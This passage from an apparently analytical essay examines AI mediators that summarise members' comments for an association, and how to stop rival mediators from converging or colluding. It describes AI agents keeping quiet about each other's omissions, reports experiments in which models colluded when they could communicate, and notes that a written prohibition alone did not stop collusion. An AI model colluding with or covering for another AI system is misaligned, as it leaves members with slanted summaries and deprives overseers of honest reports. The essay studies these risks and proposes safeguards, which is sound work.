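Rival mediators that work for a group regularly have more reason to keep quiet about each other's omissions. Suppose the association hires the same two every month and renews their contracts if members are satisfied. Each could win some praise by pointing out the other's omissions, but members who hear about omissions every month may lose confidence in both. In an invented example, a mediator gains 3 points this month by exposing its rival, then loses 1 point in each later month because of the criticism it receives in return. It does better to speak up if fewer than three months remain after this one, and to keep quiet if more than three remain. The association could change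 these incentives by paying for each omission that members confirm, or by replacing one of the mediators at random.

Advocates can also communicate more easily than sellers that see only prices, because they write to one another as part of the job. A group using them would struggle to tell a polite concession from an offer to trade favours. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate through more than prices did so to collude.

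On Habermolt, agents meet in many deliberations and rank one another's statements, so they could in principle trade high rankings. Low and colleagues report no sign of this. The memory they describe records what the user thinks, not how other agents voted, so an agent would find it hard to reward those that had ranked it highly. Trading would be easier if the agents kept notes on one another, as Fish and colleagues' sellers did in their written plans.

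Market experiments are an imperfect guide to collusion between AI mediators. A seller can measure its profit exactly after every round, whereas a mediator gets vague and delayed feedback on whether members liked its summary. This would probably make collusion between mediators harder to sustain and harder to prove.

### Different makers, instructions and interviews

Using models from different makers is the simplest remedy for convergence, but the Oxford edits suggest that it leaves a shared slant in place. The earlier finding that a mixture of nine models matched Americans' survey answers better than any single model shows that models still differ in useful ways. To find these differences, an association could give several models the same set of old comments, compare what each one leaves out, and choose the two whose omissions overlap least. This test might favor two models from the same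 maker over two from different makers.

Giving the mediators different instructions costs less and can have a large effect. Besides the Grok result, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that adding ideological viewpoints to a model's instructions shifted its edits in predictable directions. As the instructions became more conservative, the usual tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. An association could instruct one mediator to favour development and the other to oppose it, and tell its members it had done so. But whoever writes the instructions would still have some power to frame the decision, because they choose which two slants compete.

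Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether instructions can produce new ideas as well as new slants. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, and all five generally made the answers more varied by the encoder's measures. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery increased variety the most. Another version asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else, which is close to asking a second mediator to find what the first has missed.

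Both versions reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea, but neither significantly increased the number of different ideas. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that chance could easily explain. Asking a mediator to be different may therefore produce new wording for the same options. A more specific instruction, such as listing every comment that the other summary leaves out, might work better because the mediator would search the members' comments instead of relying on its own habits.

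Instructing AI agents not to collude is a less certain remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected agents' behaviour. But Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written prohibition alone did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. In an association, members could enforce the rule by checking a sample of comments against both summaries and dismissing a mediator that failed to point out an obvious omission by its rival.

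Hiding the mediators' work from each other would also make collusion harder, as the result on unequal information suggests. But a mediator that can't see its rival's summary can't correct it. The association could have each mediator submit its summary before seeing the other's, then let them publish one set of corrections each, at the same time. Mediators that don't expect to work together again have no reason to hold back corrections.

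Interviewing people about the particular question addresses convergence most directly, since it adds information that the models don't have. On Habermolt, opinions written after such an interview were clearly less alike than those that agents wrote from memory. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users who chose to be interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. An interviewer can also steer the answers. If one model interviewed all ninety residents and asked each what they wanted to build, different mediators could summarise the answers accurately and still leave out everyone who would rather keep the trees. The association could avoid this by collecting members' own words before any interview and publishing them, without names, beside both summaries.
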